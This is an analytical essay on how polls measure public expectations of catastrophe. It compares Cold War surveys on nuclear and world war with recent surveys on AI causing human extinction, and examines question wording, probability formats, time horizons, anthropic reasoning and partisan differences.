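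In 2020 a study from the Stevens Institute of Technology found that Americans, on average, put the chance of a nuclear detonation on US soil at about 50%. That average could mean that most people weighed the danger and thought the odds were even. It could also result from half of them answering 10% and the other half 90%, or from many people having no idea. The same is true of the 1954 average of fifty-fifty for another world war. Newsweek's 1982 poll on surviving a limited nuclear war offered "fifty-fifty" as one of its answer labels.

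The fall in Gallup's figure from 52% to 29% is easier to interpret than either figure alone. Some people in both years must have answered 50% because they didn't know, but there is no obvious reason for their share to have dropped by 23 points in six years. Most of the decline therefore probably reflects a real change in expectations, even if the 1983 figure was too high.

AI surveys can run into the same difficulty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how likely the audience at a Harvard University event thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the range 40–60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. People who go to a talk about AI risk are not typical, and the paper gives this self-selection as one likely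 reason for the gap. Another is that the audience picked from ranges while the researchers wrote in a number. Printed options removed the blip in the 1999 studies, but a range centred on 50% is still a convenient choice for someone without a view.

Pollsters have several ways to deal with answers of 50% that people may not mean as probabilities. They can ask, as Bruine de Bruin and Carman did, whether a number was an estimate or a guess. They can also explain the scale first. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences of its own, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. Once the answers are in, analysts can try to redistribute the surplus fifties to other values. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (2002), by Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, explored this approach. Analysts must then assume what people would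 have said if they had been thinking in numbers, and for human extinction there is little to base that assumption on.

### Percentages and odds

Even people who have a view may express it with very different numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and people with a record of accurate predictions forecast threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates and asked them for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, it asked the same group to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

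Before answering in odds, respondents saw ten examples of other probabilities. These included the 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

| Event by 2100 | Median answer in percent | Median answer in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
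| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

When these graduates answered in odds instead of percentages, their estimate was 750,000 times lower for extinction from any cause and 600,000 times lower for extinction by AI. Their answers in percentages put extinction by AI as a small but serious danger, while their answers in odds made it a third as likely as a random baby becoming president.

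The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes barely changed, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the risk of extinction from AI compared with the overall risk, but not of how likely either was. This suggests that polls are more reliable for ranking several threats on one scale than for estimating the probability of each.

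The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed. One argued that people associate percentages with events that could easily go either way, such as elections, and odds with lotteries, so that 0.1% sounds low while one in a thousand sounds high. Another thought the examples were more important, because people's answers drift towards numbers they have just seen. The two medians lie close to the example of the newborn president, which fits this explanation. A direct test would show some people the rare examples as percentages and others common events as odds.

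The percentage format also makes very small probabilities awkward to enter. To give odds of 1 in 15 million, a respondent would have to type 0.0000067%. Most people who think extinction extremely unlikely will write 1%, or perhaps 0%. Someone who believes the odds are 1 in 15 million but writes 1% has overstated their own estimate by a factor of 150,000.

Neither format clearly shows what people believe. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, point out that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. If so, asking for a percentage may have made extinction seem more plausible and pushed the answers too high. The odds may be too low, since the examples made respondents think of freak events. The institute proposed asking people whether a risk is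 higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike, so that they at least wouldn't have to come up with a number.

The effect would probably be smaller for a question like Gallup's. Americans in 1983 knew of two world wars, and the older ones had lived through both, so they had some basis for judging a third more likely than being struck by lightning. People asked about human extinction have no earlier case to compare it with. The size of the drop surprised the institute's staff, and one of them guessed that tournament participants would be less affected than the public because the participants had thought about the risks beforehand or were used to working with probabilities.

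### The same 46% twice

YouGov's two polls of April 2023 had the opposite result. After the first drew criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second within days with a much less suggestive questionnaire. It dropped a question on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and moved the question about pausing AI research to after the one about extinction. It first asked about the end of humanity in general, then listed AI as one of nine possible causes. It also let people answer that AI ending the human race was "impossible", and asked only the others how concerned they were.

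Only 10% said it was impossible. The share who were very concerned went from 19% to 18%, and the share who were somewhat concerned went from 27% to 28%, so the total stayed at 46%.

The "impossible" option could hardly have reduced the total by much, because people who think AI can't end the human race would probably have said in the first poll that they were not concerned. The other changes could have mattered more, but YouGov made them all at once, and some may have cancelled out. Removing the warning about "profound risks" should have lowered concern, while asking people to consider nine ways for humanity to end may have raised it. With 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of about three points, the second poll could also have missed a small change. Still, it shows that leading questions alone did not produce the first result.

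In the second poll, concern also seemed to depend on the question. Before the poll mentioned any causes, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, although that is only one possible cause. YouGov concluded that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event to be more probable than a broader one that includes it.

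YouGov also randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of its question on a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the technology leaders' warning, and 60% with the warning and a reply from critics. With only about 330 people per version, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Why one change mattered more

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the scale, while YouGov kept the scale and changed the questions around it. Most people can say whether AI worries them a little or a lot without calculating anything, and a fairer introduction gives them little reason to change their minds. Few people have ever tried to work out the probability of human extinction, so when a survey asks for one, they make it up on the spot using whatever cues the survey provides, such as its examples and the range of numbers that seems normal.

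Labels can also hide large differences in numerical estimates. A person who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely but would be terrible might write 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in another, and tell YouGov both times that they are "somewhat concerned". YouGov's total would stay the same even though the person's estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000. The stable 46% is therefore no evidence that people have a stable probability in mind.

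How large the contrast looks also depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million is only about two percentage points, which could be noise in an ordinary poll. But the ratio matters to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, because a 2% chance of everyone dying would justify an enormous effort and a 1 in 30 million chance would justify far less.

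A vague scale can still pick up real changes in opinion if pollsters don't change the scale. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Those figures don't show what probability respondents have in mind, but a quirk of the labels would be unlikely to affect liberals and not conservatives.

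## How far ahead the question looks, and what follows when the time runs out

A result such as "48% likely" means little without a time frame, because almost anyone would put the chance of a nuclear war higher for the next century than for next week. Pollsters in the 1980s usually gave one. In November 1983 ABC News and the Washington Post asked about "the next few years", while Roper asked about five to ten years and Gallup about ten. Others asked about the respondent's lifetime, which might mean another 60 years to a high school senior and 10 to a pensioner.

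A few nuclear questions had no time limit. In January 1985 the Los Angeles Times asked whether nuclear war was inevitable, and then asked those who said yes how many years away it was. Powell counted everyone who said yes, however distant the war they expected, along with people who called a war likely in the next few years. That was reasonable, because Powell wanted to find out how many Americans saw nuclear war in their future. But the yearly averages don't cover a fixed period, so nobody can convert the 40% for 1982 into a chance per year.

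Poll questions about AI extinction usually set no time limit. YouGov's regular question about AI ending the human race, for example, has no end date. But Rethink Priorities asked about the risk within 50 years, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the risk by 2100. AI researchers have answered similar questions both with and without a 100-year limit.

### Whether people notice the deadline

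A war within five years is also a war within ten, so a longer horizon should never lower the share of people who expect one. How fast the share should rise depends on what people believe, but someone who ignores the deadline will give the same answer for five years as for forty.

In July 1989, interviewers for Media General and the Associated Press telephoned 1,163 adults and asked whether there would be another world war. The Los Angeles Times' *49% of Americans Expect New War, Poll Says* gives the dates named by those who said yes. As running totals for the whole sample, they come to roughly this:

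| Horizon | Share of all respondents expecting a world war |
|---|---|
| Five years | 3% |
| Ten years | 17% |
| Twenty years | 30% |
| Ever | 49% |

These people clearly thought about when the war might come, and they expected it neither very soon nor far off. About 3% expected it in the next five years and 14% in the five years after that.

However, part of the rise came from the way the question was asked. Each person gave one date, so anyone who expected a war within five years also counted towards the ten-year total. An early NORC poll worked the same way. In the spring of 1945, as TIME reported, 36% of Americans expected their country to get into another war within 25 years, and a further 23% expected one within 50.

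The pattern is much flatter when pollsters ask separate samples about one horizon each. The shortest horizon is in Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans*, which reports an October 2024 survey. The longest is in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Say Nuclear War Likely This Century*, which describes a 2017 poll that asked likely voters about a period of more than 80 years. Pollsters' questions about world war cover similarly varied periods. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) includes a five-year question from Politico, and Demo Memo's *Will the U.S. Go to War?* (2019) includes a ten-year question from the General Social Survey, which NORC runs. Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010) covers a 40-year period.

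| Poll | Event | Horizon | Share expecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, October 2024 | A nuclear war | Three years | 32% |
| YouGov, late 2025 | The United States gets into a nuclear war | Ten years | 46% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2017 | A war with nuclear weapons | To the end of the century | 57% |
| Politico, February 2026 | A global war | Five years | 46% |
| General Social Survey, 2018 | The United States fights in another world war | Ten years | 50% |
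| Pew Research Center, 2010 | A world war | Forty years | 58% |

For nuclear war, the longest horizon is more than 25 times the shortest, but the share of people who expect it doesn't double. For world war, the share rises 12 percentage points when the horizon goes from 5 years to 40. In another YouGov poll, which To Vima reported, 45% of Americans expected a world war in the next five to ten years.

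These polls are up to 16 years apart, and fear of war may have changed in that time. If Americans were more afraid of war in 2026 than in 2010, a 40-year question in 2026 would have produced more than 58%, and the true effect of the horizon is larger than the table suggests. Even so, the jump from 3% in 1989 to 46% in 2026, both for a world war within five years, is too big for the news alone to explain. People who have to name a date must think about timing, while people given a single horizon probably think mainly about whether war seems a real danger and pay little attention to the number of years.

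In a 1989 Associated Press poll, 17% of respondents expected a world war within ten years. When Gallup asked about the chance of a world war over the same period that year, 29% put it at 50% or higher. Some of the difference must come from people who told Gallup 50% without expecting a war.

### A constant yearly chance

The simplest way to compare a lifetime estimate with a ten-year one is to assume that the chance of war, *p*, is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of avoiding war is then 1 − *p* for one year and (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* years, so the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

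In 1983, Fiske and colleagues surveyed people in Pittsburgh, who on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-third. For an adult with about 40 years left, that means a two-thirds chance of living those years without a nuclear war. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance of war is about 1%, because the fortieth root of two-thirds is about 0.99. Over a decade, the chance is nearly 10%. The table shows the same calculation for Chicago's estimate of one-half and for someone who puts the chance at 50% within ten years.

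| Stated chance of war | One year | Five years | Ten years | Forty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third in a lifetime (Pittsburgh) | 1.0% | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| One-half in a lifetime (Chicago) | 1.7% | 8% | 16% | 50% |
| One-half in ten years | 6.7% | 29% | 50% | 94% |

Forty years is a guess, but a different guess wouldn't change the result much. Pittsburgh's figure for a decade would be 13% with 30 years left and 8% with 50.

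Gallup's national respondents sound far gloomier. The question, as given in Slemrod (1988), *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, asked people to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 (no chance) to 10 (absolutely certain). At the end of 1983, 52% put the chance at 50% or higher. If those people thought the yearly chance would stay the same, they should have put the chance over 40 years at 94% or more. The national average for 40 years would then have been at least 49%, even if the other 48% had all said zero. Since some of them would surely have given a higher figure, the average would have been well above both Pittsburgh's one-third and Chicago's one-half.

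The surveys covered different places, and a world war need not be nuclear. Some people may also have picked the middle of Gallup's scale because they didn't know. But one would also expect the mismatch if people tend to put the chance of a frightening event between a third and a half, whether the question covers a decade or a lifetime.

People need not think the chance of nuclear war is the same every year. In 1983 a person could reasonably have thought that the next ten years were the dangerous ones, and that relations between Washington and Moscow would improve if they got through them. That person might have put the chance of war at 50% within ten years and 55% within forty. Only a lower figure for the longer period would be inconsistent.

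The same formula shows how far apart people are about extinction. In April 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade. If "likely" meant more than 50%, their answer implied a yearly chance of at least 6.7%. A large minority presumably thought extinction unlikely even within a thousand years, which implies a yearly chance below 0.07%, about a hundred times lower. Probably few people in either group had a yearly rate in mind.

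This arithmetic doesn't work on the share of people who answer "likely". Gallup's 48% in April 1982 is the share who gave that answer, and they could have had almost any chance in mind. If they all meant 60% and everyone else meant 5%, the average chance was 31%. If they meant only 30% and everyone else still meant 5%, the average was 17%. If every American had put the chance at 40%, the average would have been higher than in either case, although nobody would have thought war more likely than not.

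Fiske breaks down one of Gallup's ten-year results in more detail. About a quarter of people called nuclear war very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, while the rest said "very likely" or had no opinion. If even a few of the rest had no opinion, the median answer among those who had one was "fairly unlikely". Fiske could therefore describe the average person as thinking nuclear war fairly unlikely even though nearly half the public called it likely.

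### When the ten years were up

Gallup's questions from April 1982 and the end of 1983 each covered the next ten years. Those periods ended in April 1992 and at the end of 1993, and neither a nuclear war nor a world war had broken out. Roper's "five to ten years" was harder to score because it had no single deadline, but even the full ten years had passed by late 1993.

There was no nuclear war, so the 48% were wrong if they meant that war was certain. But someone who thought the chance of war was 50% also thought there was a 50% chance of peace, so the outcome doesn't prove them wrong.

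A more careful way to use the evidence is to ask how well each view predicted it. Take an alarmed view, on which the chance of nuclear war is 50% per decade, and a calmer one, on which it is 5%. The alarmed view gave a quiet decade a probability of 0.50, and the calmer view gave it 0.95. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, known as Bayes' theorem, the odds of the alarmed view against the calmer one should be multiplied by 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. What that does to a person's opinion depends on where they started:

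| Initial confidence in the alarmed view | After one quiet decade | After four quiet decades |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 41% |
| 50% | 34% | 7% |
| 10% | 6% | 1% |

A decade without nuclear war is evidence against the view that the danger was high, but it doesn't refute it. Someone who was nearly sure of that view in 1982 could still be fairly sure of it in 1992. Four such decades would be much stronger evidence, but only if the danger had stayed the same throughout, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Someone who says the 1980s were extremely dangerous and the 1990s were not can accept that four decades passed without nuclear war and barely change their view.

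A decade without nuclear war is even weaker evidence when the two views are closer together. Pittsburgh's estimate comes to about 10% per decade. A quiet decade multiplies the odds of that estimate against a view of 5% by about 0.95, which barely changes them. A nuclear war would have multiplied the odds of the 50% view against the 5% view by ten. A quiet decade is therefore much weaker evidence against the pessimists than a war would have been for them.

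Polling more people does not make it easier to check whether the probabilities they give are accurate. We can check a weather forecaster who often gives a 50% chance of rain by counting how many of those days were wet. Gallup interviewed a national sample in 1982, but everyone in it was forecasting the same event, so there is only one outcome against which to check people who gave a 50% chance of nuclear war by 1992.

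The periods covered by other nuclear forecasts have also ended. In June 1998, according to Moore, most Americans thought it likely that countries other than the United States would use nuclear weapons against each other within ten years, but none had done so by June 2008.

Still, the public does not always expect too much war. The 36% who told NORC in 1945 that the United States would get into another war within 25 years were right by 1950, when it entered the Korean War. The 20% who felt that the Second World War would be the last were wrong. In 1982, NORC asked about fighting in "another war" within ten years, and anyone who said yes was right by January 1991, when the United States went to war with Iraq. Demo Memo gives the later wording of this question as "another world war", and a yes to that wording would have been wrong. The same fears in 1982 could have led someone to give NORC a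 correct answer and Gallup a wrong one.

### Why expectations fell

Americans' expectations of nuclear war fell before the ten years covered by Gallup's forecasts were up. The share who thought a nuclear war involving the United States was likely within ten years dropped from 48% in April 1982 to 28% in 1991. On the world war question, the share who put the chance at 50% or higher averaged about 54% in the early 1980s and was still 49% in 1986, by Slemrod's figures. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that it then fell quickly, to 29% in 1989.

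People can't have learned this from the absence of war alone. Three years without war would lower the odds of the alarmed view against the calmer one by only about 18%, too little to explain the 20-point fall between 1986 and 1989. Quiet years also can't raise expectations of war, but Moore found that the share expecting a nuclear war had risen again to 37% by June 1998, just after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

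The number of warheads doesn't explain the figures any better. The two superpowers still had tens of thousands between them in 1991, when American fears were low. By 1998 they had dismantled thousands, and fears were higher. In late 2025, 46% expected a nuclear war, close to the 48% of 1982, though there were far fewer warheads. In West Germany, new American missiles began arriving in late 1983, but the share of people who put the chance of a world war at 50% or more fell from an average of 34% in 1981–84 to 18% in 1986.

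Poll answers seem to have followed relations between Washington and Moscow more closely than the size of the arsenals. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and signed a treaty with Reagan in 1987 to abolish a whole class of missiles, and by the end of 1989 communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. With so few polls and so much else changing, this account can't be precise.

### Extinction questions and their deadlines

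YouGov's regular question about AI has no time limit, but some other extinction questions do. The ten years in YouGov's question about the end of the human race run out in April 2033, and the 50 years in Rethink Priorities' question run out in 2073. On either date, survival is the only outcome anyone could observe, since extinction would leave nobody to check.

Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so people can score such forecasts only if extinction hasn't happened. Those who predicted it will always be scored as wrong, and a forecaster who always answers 0% will have a perfect record, whether the true risk is one in a billion or one in three.

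Surviving a decade would also be very weak evidence against the probabilities many people give. The median college graduate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 survey put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 2%. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.26% per decade. Surviving ten years would multiply the odds of that estimate being right, rather than there being no risk, by 0.997, and surviving until 2100 would multiply them by only 0.98.

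Spreading the risk evenly over time is doubtful for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had their missiles ready in 1982, so each year of the decade that passed without a nuclear war was evidence about the danger. Most of the fear of extinction from AI concerns systems more capable than people, and someone who expects those systems later will also expect most of the danger later. Suppose two people in 2023 both put the chance of extinction within 50 years at 20%, but one spreads it evenly and the other places all of it after 2038. If nothing has happened by 2033, the odds favouring the first person's forecast over a complete sceptic's should fall to about 0.96 times what they were. The second person was as confident of a quiet decade as the sceptic, and so has no reason to change their estimate.

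A forecaster who keeps postponing the danger can't be refuted this way, so it is worth asking for dates in advance. Pollsters could also ask about an event that would leave survivors, such as an AI accident that kills a million people before 2035. The nuclear pollsters did this by default, since they mostly asked about war. A dated question about a smaller disaster would not measure the fear of extinction, but if the disaster happened, survivors could confirm that the people who said yes were right.

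### What survivors can learn

Some researchers doubt that survival is evidence of safety at all. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous its history was. This is an observation selection effect, in which how people come to have evidence limits what they can infer from it.

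Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied the point to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argued that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low for any catastrophe that would destroy the observers, because the worst cases are missing from any record people survive to read. They concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for an event certain to wipe out humanity.

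The argument, applied to the polls, would invalidate the calculation for a quiet decade. Suppose a nuclear war in the 1980s would have killed everybody. Then anyone alive in 1992 to check Gallup's forecast was bound to find that there had been no war. If that makes the finding worthless as evidence, the factor should be 1 instead of 0.53, and someone who held the alarmed view in 1982 should have held it just as firmly in 1992.

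Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake because what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have. It doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. Thomas compares a long run of survival to a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row. Anyone who sees that should conclude that heads is very unlikely, even if heads would have killed them.

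Thomas illustrates the disagreement with an example borrowed from Bostrom. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She has learned nothing about small fish, because the net could not have caught any. Survivors seem to be in the same position, because they could not have observed their own extinction. But Thomas then supposes Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. She still could not have caught a small fish, but she can now infer from the size of the holes that there are none. She therefore has to consider what all her evidence supports, including the fact that she has this net, and not just whether she could have caught a small fish. For survivors, the equivalent evidence is that they are still here after so many years, which is more probable if the danger is low.

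Thomas accepts that the record of near-disasters is biased. If each supervolcanic eruption has some chance of ending all life on a planet, then among planets with the same underlying rate of eruptions, those that had more eruptions are less likely to have anyone left to count them. Survivors will therefore tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce on average, and should adjust their estimate upwards. But their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, so they should adjust it downwards too. Thomas shows that the two corrections cancel out, so survivors with a long enough record can treat the frequency they observe as roughly the true rate.

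*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. In its worked example, a cold war is equally likely to have a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving is 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so for people who find themselves alive afterwards, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. The probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to about 1%.

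The essay does the calculation under both of the main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. One treats a person as a random member of whatever population exists. The other also gives extra weight to possible worlds with more people in them. The theories differ on much, including how likely the dangerous world was before anyone looked, but both give the 90 to 1 figure. It is therefore hard to avoid the reply by switching theories, although both have strange consequences elsewhere and a better one may yet replace them.

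On the evidence so far, the factor of 0.53 for a quiet decade can be kept. For nuclear war, it would mostly hold even without that evidence. The essay credits Michael Vassar with observing that a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everybody and that the survivors would rebuild. If such wars were common, most people looking back would therefore find one in their past. Americans in 1992 found none, though many of them would still have been alive if there had been one.

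Extinction by AI has no such survivors, so the reply matters more here. It allows people to count the years since 2023 as evidence, but only a little over three and a half years passed between YouGov's first extinction poll and December 2026. Those years multiply the odds of a 50%-per-decade view against a 5%-per-decade view by about 0.8 if the danger was there from the start, and leave the odds unchanged if it has yet to arrive.

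## Who expects catastrophe

Fiske concluded that Americans' responses to the threat of nuclear war differed "surprisingly little" by age, sex, race, education, income or political ideology. In the spring of 2026, worry about AI ending humanity also differed little between most groups, but by September liberals were far more worried about it than conservatives.

### Beliefs and fears in the 1980s

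Fiske's conclusion that groups differed "surprisingly little" is firmest for beliefs, such as how likely a nuclear war was and who would survive it. But the review gives no group percentages, so the gaps could be two points or eight. Male and female high school seniors in 1982 differed by less than one percentage point on whether annihilation was coming, which is consistent with Fiske's conclusion.

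Groups differed more on questions about worry. Some studies found that women reported more anxiety than men and that college students reported more distress than their parents. Many studies of children also found high levels of concern. Social class and political ideology still made little difference.

Fiske warned against taking the gap between men and women at face value. Men may think it unmanly to admit fear, so women could report more anxiety without feeling more. Fiske also suspected that whatever stops people from admitting worry to an interviewer may stop them from admitting it to themselves, which would be very hard to test. The same doubt applies to comparisons between students and their parents.

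Since 1949, women had been less willing than men to accept the use of nuclear weapons, and on other foreign policy questions about force the gap was 5 to 10 points. Younger generations were also somewhat less accepting of force than older ones. But support for a mutual nuclear freeze, at 77% of the public, hardly varied by sex, age, income or education. If women had been much more afraid of nuclear war than men, they might have supported the freeze more, although such high overall support left little room for a gap.

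### The same groups and AI

YouGov's regular question about AI ending the human race measures worry, so its results are closer to the 1980s evidence on anxiety than to the evidence on beliefs. YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens this question between 31 March and 2 April 2026. The last column of the table leaves out people who answered "not sure".

| Group | Very or somewhat concerned | Not sure | Concerned, among those with an opinion |
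|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45% | 16% | 53% |
| Women | 46% | 20% | 57% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 22% | 55% |
| Aged 30–44 | 43% | 19% | 53% |
| Aged 45–64 | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% | 15% | 52% |
| No college degree | 46% | 22% | 59% |
| College degree | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Democrats | 52% | 12% | 59% |
| Independents | 38% | 22% | 49% |
| Republicans | 48% | 17% | 58% |

Sex and age made almost no difference. Among people with an opinion, those without a degree were 12 points more likely to be concerned than graduates. This gap doesn't appear in the full sample because more than a fifth of people without a degree had no opinion, compared with a tenth of graduates. Democrats and Republicans were four points apart in the full sample and one point apart among people with an opinion. With only about 300 to 400 people from each party, even a nine-point gap could be due to chance.

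Women and men differed much more in the feelings they reported. In the same survey, 27% of women and 19% of men said that advances in AI made them feel scared, and 20% of women but only 8% of men felt overwhelmed. Fiske's caution would explain this if women were just more willing to choose such words. But YouGov also asked whether AI's effects on society would be good or bad, which calls for a judgement rather than a feeling. On that question, 39% of men and 23% of women expected positive effects. Women therefore seem to have a more negative view of AI in general, even though they are no more worried than men that it will end the human race.

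Age shows a similar contrast between AI in general and extinction, as the answers to Pew Research Center's question on general concern suggest:

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 59% |

In Pew's 2024 survey, the oldest group was 20 points more concerned about AI than the youngest. Two years later the gap was four points, mostly because young adults had become more concerned. This resembles the nuclear surveys of students, but the young adults in Pew's survey may have been thinking about jobs. 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Worry about jobs doesn't imply worry about extinction, and in YouGov's survey the under-30s were no more concerned about extinction than pensioners were.

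### How little demographics explain

Group averages are also of little use for predicting an individual's views. In *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 aspects of AI. The list included superintelligence and handing over control to AI, but not extinction. Travis M. then tried to predict each person's average concern from twelve traits, including age, sex, education, income, religion, politics and knowledge of AI.

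Together, the twelve traits explained 8% of the variation. Guessing each person's level of concern from all twelve would produce squared errors only 8% smaller, on average, than guessing the overall average every time. The true figure is probably nearer 5%, because with 403 people, twelve traits with no connection to AI would appear to explain about 3% by chance. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, while politics and knowledge of AI made no detectable difference.

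Age and income gave little indication of how worried a person was about AI. People who worried about one aspect of AI tended to worry about the others too, and a single underlying level of concern accounted for about half of the variation across all 16 answers.

Researchers in the 1980s also found that worry about nuclear war varied with people's outlook. Fiske describes preliminary work that sorted people by their attitude to the threat. "Romanticists" trusted that human goodness would prevent a war and reported little anxiety. "Hedonists" thought a war quite probable and wanted to enjoy life in the meantime, but were only moderately worried. "Disarmists" worried most. A hedonist and a disarmist could be the same age and sex and vote the same way. Reported nuclear anxiety also correlated with low self-esteem, drug use and a lack of social support, though it was unclear whether the anxiety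 caused these problems or resulted from them.

### How liberals and conservatives moved apart

YouGov found that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives (from 45% to 44%).

The 17-point gap in concern between liberals and conservatives seems to have opened late. Politics did not predict overall concern in the Clearer Thinking study of October 2025, and in April 2026 Democrats were only four points more concerned than Republicans about AI ending the human race. The comparison isn't exact, because many Democrats don't call themselves liberal and the Clearer Thinking study didn't cover extinction. But if the 17-point gap had existed in April, the gap between the parties would probably have been larger.

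Other polls from 2026 break down results by party on different questions. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) covered likely voters' views on losing control of AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered the seriousness of AI's risks. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an Associated Press and NORC poll on the speed of AI development.

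| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early in the year | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| YouGov, April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| AIPI, June | Agree that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, which Congress should address | 87% | 82% | 5 points |
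| YouGov, September | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Fortune, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |

The two largest gaps are also the two most recent, but the questions had changed too. AIPI asked people whether they agreed with a statement that few would object to, which combined a claim about danger with a demand that Congress act. A Republican who thought the danger small might still have wanted Congress to deal with it. People asked whether AI is moving "too fast" may answer by judging current policy, which Republicans have more reason to defend while their party is in power.

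Independents were the least concerned about extinction in April, at 38%, yet Fox News found them the most likely to view AI unfavourably. 64% of them did, compared with 61% of Democrats, while most Republicans, 53%, had a favourable view. Independents seem more inclined to dislike AI than to fear that it will kill everybody.

### The issue or the president

Liberals may have become more worried because of what AI companies and their systems did, or because Donald Trump is president. Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023, when the Democrat Joe Biden was president, and the order reversed under Trump, a Republican. Both results make sense if people trust their own side to handle a danger and distrust the other.

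If that were the only cause, conservatives should have become much less worried, but their figure fell by only one point. A combination of two causes would fit better. If news about AI raised concern equally in both groups, and the change of president raised it among liberals and lowered it by the same amount among conservatives, then the news added 9 points and the change of president moved each group by 10. Together these give the 19-point rise among liberals and the one-point fall among conservatives. The assumption that both groups reacted equally is only a guess, but it shows how news about AI could have made conservatives more worried even though their overall figure barely changed.

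The split between the parties doesn't seem to be simply a reaction to Trump's presidency, because their views on extinction were still close more than a year after he took office in January 2025. Something in 2026 probably made AI a more partisan issue. Fortune reports that Trump resisted calls to slow AI development because China would gain an advantage, while even the leaders of some AI companies wanted a slowdown. People often take cues from politicians they like, so his public stand could have divided the parties even though his election had not.

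The two sides also have different priorities for AI. In the same poll, Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm. In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. found conservatives slightly less concerned than progressives about AI causing inequality or discrimination. People with such priorities could reach different views of AI without considering who is president. But these differences in outlook long predate 2026, so they can't by themselves explain why the gap opened when it did.

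Fiske found little difference between liberals and conservatives in either beliefs or emotions about nuclear war, even though Reagan, a Republican, opposed the freeze in the early 1980s. This suggests that fear of a catastrophe doesn't automatically follow party loyalty. If it did, liberals should have been much more afraid than conservatives. Some studies found that antinuclear activists were more often liberals and Democrats, but others didn't.

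Reagan won 59% of the vote in 1984. If 77% of voters supported the nuclear freeze, the same share as among other Americans, then at least 36% of voters both supported it and voted for Reagan. By this rough estimate, at least three in five Reagan voters wanted a policy he opposed. Similarly, about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, under a president who doesn't want to slow it down.

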